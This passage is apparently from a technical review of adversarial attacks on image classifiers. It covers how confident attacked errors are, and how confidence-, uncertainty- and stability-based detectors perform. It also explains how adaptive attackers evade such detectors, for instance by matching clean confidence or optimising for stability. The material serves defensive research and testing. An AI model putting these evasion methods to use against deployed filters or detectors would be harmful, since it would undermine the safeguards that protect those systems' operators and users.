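The same attack can produce confident errors on one network and low-confidence errors on another. The RBF network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence on those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. An attack that moves a digit away from the stored pattern for its correct class lowers the network's response, but doesn't necessarily bring the digit close to another pattern. In the maxout network, whose logits are nearly linear, a change that lowers one logit can keep raising another.

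Adversarial training reduces confidence less reliably than it reduces errors. After this training, the maxout network made far fewer errors under attack, but its average confidence when wrong fell only from 97.6% to 81.4%.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) made a much larger comparison, between 71 published networks trained to resist attacks and the same designs trained in the ordinary way. The ordinary networks were highly confident in both right and wrong answers, and when attacked with projected gradient descent, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The robust networks were less confident overall, especially in their mistakes.

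Grabinski and colleagues also used a black-box attack called Squares, which alters an image at random within a budget until the label changes. For some networks, they report how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 design, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
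| ResNet-18 design, adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial training | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that the confidence of wrong answers depends on the attack. Under projected gradient descent, a wrong answer from this network had higher confidence than a right one about 91% of the time. Under Squares, a wrong answer had lower confidence 83% of the time, so the errors looked much like ordinary mistakes. The two attacks also differ in how they choose changes to the image, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

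(The average calibration errors in the same paper are hard to interpret. For the ordinary networks it is 0.67 on clean CIFAR-10 images. Networks that are right about 95% of the time and highly confident can't have an expected calibration error anywhere near that.)

Robust networks may be less confident because their logits change more slowly as the pixels change. An attack with the usual $\varepsilon$ then barely crosses the decision boundary, if at all. If so, a larger $\varepsilon$ should restore the confident errors. Stutz and colleagues' results for house numbers fit this. They rejected every image whose confidence fell below a threshold that kept 99% of correctly classified clean images. Among the images that passed, a network with adversarial training at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ got 56.0% wrong under attacks of that size and 88.4% under attacks twice as large.

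Their own method trains a network to be unsure about attacked images. For each training image, an attack looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The network then learns to output a mixture of the right answer and equal probabilities for all classes. The weight on the right answer is

$$\lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{10}$$

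With ten classes, a perturbation a tenth of the allowed size gives the true class a target probability of 41%. At half the allowed size, the target is barely above 10%, which is the same as for every other class. Stutz and colleagues then attacked the finished networks in many different ways and counted the worst result for each image. These are the error rates among images that passed the confidence threshold:

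| Training | SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 | SVHN, L2 norm 2 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | CIFAR-10, L2 norm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 56.0% | 99.4% | 62.7% | 98.4% |
| For low confidence under attack | 39.1% | 29.0% | 68.4% | 52.2% |

The low-confidence training helped most against L2 attacks, which neither it nor adversarial training had used. On CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than adversarial training against the attack that both had used. It made confident errors rarer and harder to find, but did not eliminate them. On SVHN, the best single attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, and combining seven attacks, with 84 runs in total, raised it to 39.1%. An experimenter who ran one attack once could easily conclude that a network like this makes only low-confidence errors.

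In more recent measurements, confidence also varies with the training method. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports results for several kinds of network under projected gradient descent with $\varepsilon$ from 0.02 to 0.1. Two forms of adversarial training gave the most robustness but lowered confidence, in one case to an extremely low level. Stutz and colleagues' method kept confidence minimal at every attack strength, whether or not the answers were right. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that, at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, a version of CLIP tuned for calibrated uncertainty had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack and a lower calibration error than earlier robust versions.

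Confident errors still occur in new systems. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes attacks that alter a band at the top or bottom of a picture to fool a detector of AI-made images. The bottom-band attack raised the share of fakes accepted as real from 1.0% to 35.6%, with a calibration error of 0.25. If both figures describe the attacked fakes alone and all the miscalibration is overconfidence, the wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 70%. This lower bound is well above the 50% minimum for two classes, but well below the 97% average that Goodfellow and colleagues found on ordinary networks.

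### What a confidence test would miss

An adversarial image does not have to be misclassified with high confidence. If someone deliberately changes a picture of a cat so that a classifier labels it a dog, the attack has succeeded whether the confidence is 51% or 99%. Requiring high confidence would exclude most of the images produced by DeepFool and the default Carlini and Wagner attack, which are both standard ways to measure a network's robustness.

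A test for confident errors would tend to miss any attack that minimises the perturbation or stops when the label changes. It would also miss fixed-budget attacks whose budget is barely large enough to change the label, and many attacks on adversarially trained networks. Flagging low-confidence predictions instead catches some of these attacks. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that a Carlini and Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ failed to get past such a check. But the check would also flag many images with ordinary noise, so it can't replace the signature as a way to tell adversarial examples from ordinary noise.

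Finding few confident errors in a batch is weaker evidence of noise than finding many is of an attack, because some attacks also produce few. Suppose that half of all attackers minimise the perturbation and half use a large fixed perturbation budget, and that many confident errors appear in 10% of batches from the first group, 90% from the second and 5% of batches with ordinary noise. Finding many then multiplies the odds of an attack over noise by 10, while finding few multiplies the odds of noise over an attack by only 1.9.

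An attacker who doesn't know which model the investigator will use, as with reCAPTCHA, has a reason to use larger perturbations, because Szegedy and colleagues' smallest ones seldom fooled a network trained on different images. But the attacker chooses how far to push an image past the decision boundary of their own model. The investigator's model has a different boundary, so a perturbation designed to give 99% confidence may barely cross it or not reach it.

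## Whether the test works against an attacker who knows about it

Security researchers object to the confidence signature as a definition because an attack is a search, and the attacker decides what to search for. If investigators look for confident errors, an attacker can search for errors made with 60% confidence. If they also flag low confidence, the attacker can aim for whatever confidence the network usually has on clean photographs. Any pattern that a test computes from the network's outputs can become one more requirement in the search. On this view, a definition should leave out the pattern and state only what the attacker wants and within what limits:

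$$\text{find } \delta \in S \ \text{ such that } \ f(x+\delta) \neq y$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted class, $y$ is the true class, and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. The network is robust on the image $x$ if no perturbation in $S$ makes it predict a class other than $y$. Otherwise it is vulnerable, regardless of its confidence in the wrong class.

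The main evidence for this view comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), in which Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods and defeated all of them. They conclude that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples are not.

However, each further requirement rules out some perturbations, and a strict enough one might rule out all those in $S$ that cause an error. An attacker can easily meet a confidence requirement, because the Carlini and Wagner attack has a setting for the margin by which the wrong class wins. Whether an attacker can meet a harder requirement depends on the network, and researchers mostly find out by attempting the attack.

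### Explaining pictures and screening them

Whoever made a set of odd pictures, such as those from reCAPTCHA, usually did not expect the test and had no reason to hide a pattern. Knowing what ordinary attacks produce by default therefore helps someone trying to explain the pictures. A company that screens uploads has a harder task, because some uploaders gain by getting past the filter and can study it beforehand. The company also has to judge each picture without knowing its true class.

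Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists, which is roughly the reCAPTCHA case. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but doesn't have the detector itself, and practises on a substitute. Attacks by the last two are adaptive attacks.

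Studies of detectors usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and one near 0 means the detector almost always scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. For practical use, the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more informative.

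### Thresholds on confidence

The simplest detector flags an image when the network's top class probability is too low or the entropy of its output is too high. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* on two networks that classify CIFAR-100 images. They set the threshold to flag 5% of the clean images that the network classified correctly. On a VGG16, the detector caught 81% of successful DeepFool images and 70% of successful Carlini and Wagner images, with both attacks set to stop close to the decision boundary. It caught only 15% of successful images from projected gradient descent, which continues past the boundary and produces high-confidence errors.

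Against a strong attack, the same detector can do much worse than guessing. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent. When low confidence was used to detect attacked images, the AUC was 0.37 at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, 0.11 at 4/255 and 0.02 at 8/255. An AUC of 0.02 means that the attacked image had higher confidence than the clean one in about 98% of pairs.

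A detector that flagged unusually high confidence would have done very well there, and one that flagged both extremes could have caught DeepFool too. But an attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by stopping when the confidence was in the range where most clean images lie.

### Uncertainty from many passes

Bayesian detectors try to measure something that the softmax output leaves out, which is how well the training data determined the network's answer. A common approximation is to run the network many times with a random selection of its units switched off, as Tuna and colleagues did. If $p_1, \dots, p_T$ are the probabilities from $T$ passes and $\bar p$ is their average, the mutual information is

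$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

where $H$ is entropy. Suppose that two passes both give (0.5, 0.5). The entropy of the average is 0.69, and so is the average entropy, so the mutual information is zero. The passes agree that the picture is ambiguous. If one pass gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is again (0.5, 0.5), but the mutual information is 0.37 because the passes disagree.

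Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argue that mutual information is the better detector. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high entropy although nobody has attacked it, whereas a picture unlike anything in the training data should make the passes disagree. They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs. The images that the detector was supposed to leave alone included some with Gaussian noise added, a control that most studies of detectors omit. These are the AUCs for attacks that changed the label, at the smaller of two perturbation sizes:

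| Attack | Entropy, one pass | Entropy, average of 20 passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Iterated, with momentum | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.67 |

The low entropy figures support the confidence signature. Under the two iterated attacks, the network was nearly always more certain about an attacked photograph than about one from the mixed set of clean and noisy photographs. Smith and Gal give only one figure for the whole set, so the result could be weaker against noisy photographs alone. Mutual information did better than chance against the iterated attacks, but not well enough for a reliable filter.

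Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. With two classes and an average top probability of 0.99, that limit is 0.056. An attack that makes the averaged prediction nearly certain therefore also forces the mutual information close to zero, so it no longer indicates disagreement.

Researchers mapped the uncertainty of a network trained on MNIST and found "holes" where it confidently classified meaningless pictures as digits. They think this happens because switching units off explores only variations of one trained network. Combining several networks trained from different starting weights filled some of the holes.

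Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, showed that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal on a wrong answer. They used a Gaussian process classifier, which reports an uncertainty with each prediction, and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a wrong answer with over 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than the original image. The search always changed the answer, although the confidence often fell just short of the target, at about 94.8%. Keeping the uncertainty down required little or no increase in the average perturbation size, which rose from 0.029 to 0.030 on handwritten 3s and 8s and stayed at 0.053 on 1s and 9s.

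Many of these examples then fooled a Bayesian neural network too, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such measures can't serve as a defence, since different Bayesian models learn similar confidence and uncertainty features. Their tasks were small, with two classes and 750 training examples. They also report that the Bayesian network was unsure when ordinary Carlini and Wagner examples fooled it. But they set the attack's margin to 0.7, which with two classes means aiming for only 67% confidence, so the comparison doesn't show what a more confident ordinary attack would have done.

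### Adding noise and watching the answer

Two detectors from 2019, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Roth and colleagues, add random noise to an incoming image and check whether the prediction or its confidence changes. Both are based on the idea that an attack usually leaves an image closer to the decision boundary than a typical photograph is.

Ford and colleagues' formula for a flat boundary, $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, shows how this works. Take a clean image at a distance $d$ of 0.1 and noise with $\sigma = 0.05$:

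| Image | Distance from the boundary | Chance that noise changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 2.3% |
| Attacked, just past the boundary | 0.002 | 48% |
| Attacked, further past | 0.05 | 16% |
| Attacked, as far past as the clean image was in front | 0.1 | 2.3% |

Noise changes the label of the barely successful attack about half the time, which fits Dziedzic and Krishnan's finding that noise often restores the right label after a small attack. But the attack in the last row is exactly as stable as the clean image. If boundaries were always flat, a noise test, like confidence, would measure how far the image is from the boundary. It could do better than confidence only if the wrong region were narrow enough for noise to push the image out sideways.

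Kalita and Singh put the same point in terms of logits, without assuming a flat boundary. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the top two logits and $\Delta$ the change in all the logits when someone alters the image. For a new class $j$ to overtake the predicted class $\hat y$, it must gain at least $\gamma$ on it, so

$$\gamma \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat y} \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

If an image's top two logits differ by 0.1, its class can change when the logits move by as little as 0.07. If they differ by 14.4, the median gap for Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 network, the logits must move by at least 10.2. This gap can be calculated from the original output, so a stability test adds information only if the logits move by different amounts for right and wrong answers that start with the same logits.

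On clean images they barely do. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.515. Attacked images are different, as these results for the 14 networks show:

| Detector | $\varepsilon$ = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low top probability | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Instability under faint noise | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
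| Instability under six mild changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Movement of the last hidden layer under the same changes | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The six changes were a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, very faint noise ($\sigma = 0.01$), blur and JPEG compression. The test with noise alone failed as the flat-boundary calculation predicts, since the stronger attacks made images more stable than clean ones. Blur and compression can partly remove a perturbation instead of adding another, which probably explains much of the difference. Stronger noise might have done better.

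Ordinary noise can also make a network's answers unstable. On CIFAR-10 pictures with four kinds of ordinary noise, the same networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. Blurring those pictures and checking whether the answer changed detected the errors with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the logit gap. An answer that changes under blur may therefore depend on an attacker's perturbation or on sensor noise, and the change alone doesn't show which.

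### What the study of ten detectors found

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second network to recognise attacks, three used principal component analysis to look for statistical oddities, two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network. Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them.

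Attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector defeated the remaining detectors. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST. Smith and Gal call a detector based on dropout uncertainty a partial exception to these failures.

Two of the second-network detectors show how much less effective a detector can be when the attacker knows about it. One adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class network, and the other trains a separate network to tell clean images from attacked ones. On MNIST, they caught 98.5% and 98% of adversarial examples from a zero-knowledge attacker. An attacker who knew about them succeeded every time, and the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. On CIFAR-10, they performed poorly even against a zero-knowledge attacker, because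 catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of clean images.

These defences failed because a classifier and its detector together form another classifier, with "adversarial" as one of its classes, and this combined classifier has sensitive directions of its own. Training it on examples of one attack teaches it to recognise that attack's output but does little to remove other errors nearby.

Carlini and Wagner also found that an adaptive attack can fail because the researcher designed it badly. Attacks that used the most obvious objective often made a detector look considerably more robust than it was. A failed adaptive attack is therefore much weaker evidence about a detector's robustness than a successful one.

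### Attacks of varying confidence

An attacker doesn't always need to know about a detector to evade it. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that several leading detectors become much less effective when the attack's confidence varies from image to image. The paper suggests that the traits these detectors rely on may appear only in adversarial examples near the decision boundary.

Their own detector masks one pixel at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted class changes. For an attacked image near the decision boundary, these changes vary more from pixel to pixel than they do for a clean image. The basic version also failed on confident attacks, so they extended it to the middle layers of the network. An attacked image starts out almost identical to the original but ends up in another class, so its internal representation must move away from the original's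 layer by layer. They expected the middle layers to retain some uncertainty even when the output has none, and they report that the extended version detected attacks with a mix of confidence levels.

With ordinary attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the detection rates were as follows. Each cell gives the rate at 1% false alarms and then at 5%:

| Detector | Carlini and Wagner | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign |
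|---|---|---|---|
| Density of features plus dropout uncertainty | 1%, 9% | 54%, 61% | 4%, 20% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 55%, 98% | 52%, 85% | 29%, 82% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57%, 95% | 41%, 86% | 4%, 16% |
| Masking pixels, several layers | 86%, 98% | 96%, 98% | 82%, 99% |

Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how an image's neighbours are spaced in the hidden layers, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the image's features are from those typical of a class. The last three detectors had trained on 1,000 examples of the attack they were tested against, which gave them an advantage. Even so, a detector with a good AUC could still catch few adversarial images at a low false-alarm rate. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the pixel-masking detector had an AUC of 0.958 against the Carlini and Wagner attack but caught only 7% of the adversarial images at a 1% false-alarm rate.

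### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that anyone with a detector that withstands every attack up to size $\varepsilon$ could in principle build a classifier that withstands every attack up to size $\varepsilon/2$. This result is a general reason to doubt strong claims about detection.

The proof is short. Suppose that the classifier and detector together accept a clean image $x$ and label it correctly, and that they reject or correctly label every image within $\varepsilon$ of it. Now an attacker hands over an image $x'$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. The new classifier works like this:

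1. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x'$ for one that the detector accepts.
2. Output the label of that image.

The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x'$, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$. Since the detector also accepts that image, its label is correct. The new classifier is therefore right wherever the old pair met the conditions, and its error rate under attack is no higher than theirs.

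Nobody could run this classifier, because the search covers far too many images, but it is useful for checking published results. Tramèr examined a number of detectors and found that most of the claims, if true, would imply classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built. Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough, or they had tested their detectors with weak attacks.

The theorem also applies to detectors that use a confidence threshold. Stutz and colleagues' networks rejected images they classified with low confidence, but attacks still got many wrong answers past the threshold, which is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem concerns the worst perturbation within the limit, so it doesn't rule out a test that recognises most adversarial images made by someone who wasn't trying to evade it.

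### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors look at more than the final output, but not all their designers have tested them against adaptive attacks. Capelli and colleagues did not. Their method summarises the activity in each of many layers and estimates which class that layer favors. It then compares the whole sequence with the usual sequence for the predicted class. The table gives the share of images flagged at the threshold described above, with 5% false alarms on correctly classified clean pictures:

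| Images | VGG16, top probability | VGG16, many layers | Vision transformer, top probability | Vision transformer, many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 18% | 23% | 31% | 49% |
| Projected gradient descent | 15% | 27% | 29% | 47% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepFool | 81% | 64% | 70% | 77% |
| Strongest ordinary corruption | 32% | 46% | 35% | 43% |

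Using many layers helped the method detect confident attacks, but it still missed about half or more of them. On the VGG16, it flagged heavily corrupted pictures more often than pictures attacked with projected gradient descent. An alarm may be a reasonable warning that something is wrong with a picture, but it is weak evidence that anyone attacked it.

The detector in *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines a network that recognises types of attack with measures of how much predictions and hidden features change across ten random alterations of the image. Its average AUC was 0.918 over five types of attack, but fell to 0.865 on a mixture of gradient attack and geometric distortion that was not in its training data. All these attacks targeted the image classifier and none tried to evade the detector, so the results don't show how well it would resist an attacker who knows about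 it.

Kalita and Singh did run an adaptive attack against their stability test, on four networks. The attacker tried to fool the network and keep the answer stable under the six changes at the same time, giving stability no weight, some weight or a lot:

| $\varepsilon$ | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the answer | AUC of the stability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | none | 98% | 0.81 |
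| 4/255 | some | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | a lot | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | none | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | some | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | a lot | 9% | 0.05 |

When the attack put a lot of weight on stability, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but hardly any of them still fooled the network. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker could rarely make an image that both looked stable and fooled the network. This is the strongest sign in these studies that a requirement can be hard for an attacker to meet. In the middle rows, however, an attacker at 8/255 could keep 86% of the successes while reducing the test's AUC to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only this one form of adaptive attack and do not claim that the networks are robust.

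*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that protects CLIP-style models. The detector compares the picture with 70 general descriptions in seven groups, such as animals, vehicles and food, and condenses the similarity scores into 43 numbers. These measure how the scores spread over the groups, how far they lie from those of clean pictures, and how much they change after a slight shift or blur of the picture. A small network then uses the 43 numbers to classify the picture as clean or adversarial.

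This detector had an AUC of at least 0.91 against the attack it was trained on, in all 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack. When it was trained only on projected gradient descent, its AUC against four other attacks was at least 0.90. The AUC from using the top probability alone ranged from 0.58 to almost 1. It was sometimes higher than the detector's, for instance 0.995 compared with 0.917 for the Carlini and Wagner attack on one model with Tiny-ImageNet pictures.

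Against attacks designed with the detector in mind, the detector's average AUC was 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another set of small photographs. It still beat four detectors based on distances between image representations, the best of which reached 0.75. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with equal spread, a filter with an AUC of 0.79 would catch about 31% of attacks at 5% false alarms. The same assumption gives 93% for an ordinary attack with an AUC of 0.987, which matches the 92.85% that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured.

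They don't report how many of the detector-aware attacks still fooled the model, so it isn't clear whether evading the detector made the attacks less effective, as it did in Kalita and Singh's experiment. A better-designed attack could lower the detection rate further.

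## How to run the test: controls, measurements and statistics

To test a set of pictures for the confidence signature, an investigator compares a network's answers on those pictures with its answers on the same photographs altered by several kinds of noise instead of the suspect perturbation. The test suits pictures whose maker wasn't trying to evade it. It works best when the clean originals are available, because the investigator can then subtract each original from its altered version to get the perturbation.

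### When the originals are available

The two versions of each picture have to line up exactly. If somebody has cropped, resized or compressed only one of them, the difference will include those changes too, so the investigator needs to put the original through the same steps before subtracting.

The classifier's own preprocessing can also affect the results, so every set of images must go through the same code. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that resizing an image by a single pixel can largely undo an attack, and that multi-step attacks transferred poorly between different ways of padding the image's edges, even when there were only four. A screenshot that a browser has rescaled may no longer contain a working attack.

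Writing $\delta$ for the suspect perturbation and $n$ for the number of values in an image, the investigator prepares eight sets:

| Set | How to make it | What it rules out if it does much less harm than the suspect images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean originals | Leave them as they are | Mistakes the network makes anyway |
| Suspect images | Leave them as they are | (the set under test) |
| Size-matched Gaussian noise | Add noise with $\sigma = \|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{n}$ | The overall size of the change |
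| Random sign noise | Add $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to each value, with $\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_\infty$ | The largest change to any one value |
| Damage-matched noise | Raise $\sigma$ until accuracy equals that on the suspect images | Not used for harm; it shows how confident mistakes are at equal accuracy |
| Flipped perturbation | Mirror $\delta$ and add it to the same original | The values and texture of $\delta$, wherever they fall |
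| Shuffled perturbation | Move the pixels of $\delta$ to random positions | The values of $\delta$ without their pattern |
| Moved perturbation | Add $\delta$ to a different original | A pattern that harms any picture |

Random sign noise is the stricter of the two size controls. If the suspect perturbation changes a few pixel values a lot and the rest very little, sign noise with the same maximum change has a much larger L2 norm than the perturbation.

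Clipping can make a noise control weaker than intended, so the investigator should measure each norm after clipping and rounding, and increase the noise until its norm matches that of the adversarial perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues avoided the problem by rescaling pixel values to between 40 and 215 before adding perturbations of up to 40. That isn't possible with pictures that somebody else has already altered.

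Each original needs several draws of noise, perhaps 20, so that one unusual draw doesn't decide the result. It also helps to repeat the test with stronger noise, as Sutton and colleagues did at 2, 5 and 10 times the size of the smallest successful attack. They counted an image as a failure if any of 2,000 draws changed its label, which is a good way to check whether any noise causes an error. The aim here is to measure how often noise causes errors, so the right figure is the average error rate per draw.

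Damage-matched noise takes more work because its $\sigma$ has to be found by search. The investigator starts from the size-matched $\sigma$ and doubles it until the network's accuracy on the noisy images falls below its accuracy on the suspect images, then searches between the last two values for the $\sigma$ at which the accuracies match. This search should use separate clean images of similar difficulty, so that chance errors in the test images don't influence the choice. Each network needs its own $\sigma$.

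Sometimes no $\sigma$ lowers accuracy as much as the attack does. An attack can reduce accuracy to zero, but a network that only guesses is still right on some images, and noise that strong may hide the object from people too. The investigator can then weaken the suspect perturbation, multiplying it by 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, until a tolerable level of noise does as much damage. Weakening an attack also moves the image back towards the decision boundary, which lowers confidence, so a fairer comparison tests several strengths of both the perturbation and the noise and plots confidence in mistakes against accuracy.

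### Flipping or moving the perturbation

Gaussian noise matches the size of an adversarial perturbation but not its texture. A flipped copy of the perturbation has the same norms and texture, and differs only in its alignment with the image.

Elsayed and colleagues used vertically flipped perturbations as a control in an experiment on human vision. They attacked ten networks at once, kept only the perturbations that fooled all ten, and tested these on two other networks. Those two networks classified 6% to 17% of the attacked images correctly, depending on the network and the type of object. With the perturbations flipped, they classified 85% to 95% correctly and assigned at most 1.5% to the attacker's chosen class. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy therefore depended on how the perturbation lined up with the image.

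They then showed the images to people for about 70 milliseconds each. Most people made more mistakes with the attacked images than with the flipped controls: 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage. Without the flipped controls, the extra mistakes could have been due to any visible speckle making a briefly shown image harder to recognise.

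Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later switched to left-right flips in some experiments. They consider this a more conservative control because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. They also point out that, even with flipped controls, a large perturbation may cover the parts of the picture that distinguish the two classes, while its flipped version may cover something unimportant. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rate was 13.5% on attacked images and 8.9% on flipped controls, so some of the effect may have come from covering up details.

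Ordinary blur and compression raise a similar problem. Blurring changes an image mostly at the edges of objects. A flipped copy of that change no longer falls on those edges, so it would probably do less harm than the original change, even without an attack. If the suspect pictures look soft or blocky, the investigator should include blurred and compressed sets that match the damage, as well as noisy ones.

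A perturbation that still works after flipping or moving may be a universal perturbation, a single pattern designed to fool a network on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built one by going through a set of photographs and, whenever the pattern did not yet fool the network on a photograph, adding the smallest further change that did. At an L2 norm of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 5 levels per value, the pattern fooled an ImageNet network on 85% of new images, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same norm. An ordinary adversarial perturbation computed for one image and added to others also fooled the network far less often than the universal pattern.

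Flipping doesn't reliably make a universal perturbation harmless either. *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) compares universal perturbations with ones made for a single image, using networks that locate a person's joints. The single-image perturbations reduced performance to between 5% and 10% of its original level, but only to about 70% to 75% when flipped. Universal perturbations did as much harm flipped as unflipped. If the flipped and moved versions remain harmful, the investigator should look at the noise and shuffled sets. Harm that disappears when the pixels are shuffled depends on a pattern, which could be a universal attack or a fixed overlay like the shapes on hCaptcha's pictures.

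### Checking the pictures with people

People need to label the suspect images too, without a time limit, since an altered image is an adversarial example only if its true class hasn't changed. Their labels provide another control, because if people and networks misclassify the same images, the perturbation has probably just removed information.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019), in *A blessing in disguise*, made this comparison with single letters and digits, testing 77 online workers and text-recognition software at eight levels of distortion. Each level meant five more additions of Gaussian noise or five more steps of the fast gradient sign method. As the noise increased, people's accuracy fell steadily while the software performed well. Under the attack, the software's accuracy fell sharply and people were more robust.

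The noise and the attack were not matched in size. Independent doses of noise partly cancel, while the steps of an attack can all add up. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and nothing is clipped, the noise had a $\sigma$ of 0.22 at the first level and 0.63 at the last, while the attack changed each value by at most 0.1 at the first and 0.8 at the last. Weak noise therefore doesn't explain why the software tolerated the lower levels. But people may have found the noise harder partly because there was more of it.

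Zhang and colleagues also found that turning every pixel black or white before recognition removed most of the attack's effect. They then designed perturbations to survive this cleaning. On easy CAPTCHAs, the software read 68.4% correctly when the perturbations weren't designed to survive cleaning and none when they were, while people read 94% in both cases. An attack could therefore work on raw pictures but not on cleaned ones, or the reverse, so an investigator should test both.

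### When the originals are missing

Making the flipped, shuffled and moved sets requires the original images, because the perturbation is isolated by subtracting each original from its perturbed version. Balaban's design for reCAPTCHA can't produce these sets because its 100 clean and 100 noisy pictures are different photographs.

The clean and noisy sets are comparable only if their scenes are equally difficult. Suppose a network classifies 80% of the clean pictures correctly and 50% of the noisy ones, but the noisy pictures show smaller, more distant cars, and it would classify only 60% of those pictures correctly without the noise. The gap is 30 percentage points, but the perturbation caused only 10 of them. Adding Gaussian noise to the clean pictures doesn't fix this, because they still show easier scenes. The investigator can reduce the problem by matching pictures on the type of object,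 its size and how much of it is visible, ideally with help from people who don't know the purpose of the test.

The investigator also has to estimate how strong the noise is. In a flat area such as a clear sky, neighbouring pixels would be nearly equal without noise, so most of the difference between them comes from the noise. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, then

$$\hat\sigma = \frac{\mathrm{median}\,|x_i - x_{i+1}|}{0.6745\,\sqrt{2}}$$

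The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because each difference contains the noise of two pixels, and 0.6745 converts the median of a normal distribution's absolute values into its standard deviation. A median difference of 9.5 levels gives a $\sigma$ of about 10. The estimate is too high in textured areas such as grass and gravel, because the formula counts texture as noise, and too low if blur or compression has smoothed the picture. It also doesn't distinguish random noise from an attack of the same size, which is acceptable here because it only sets the strength of the control.

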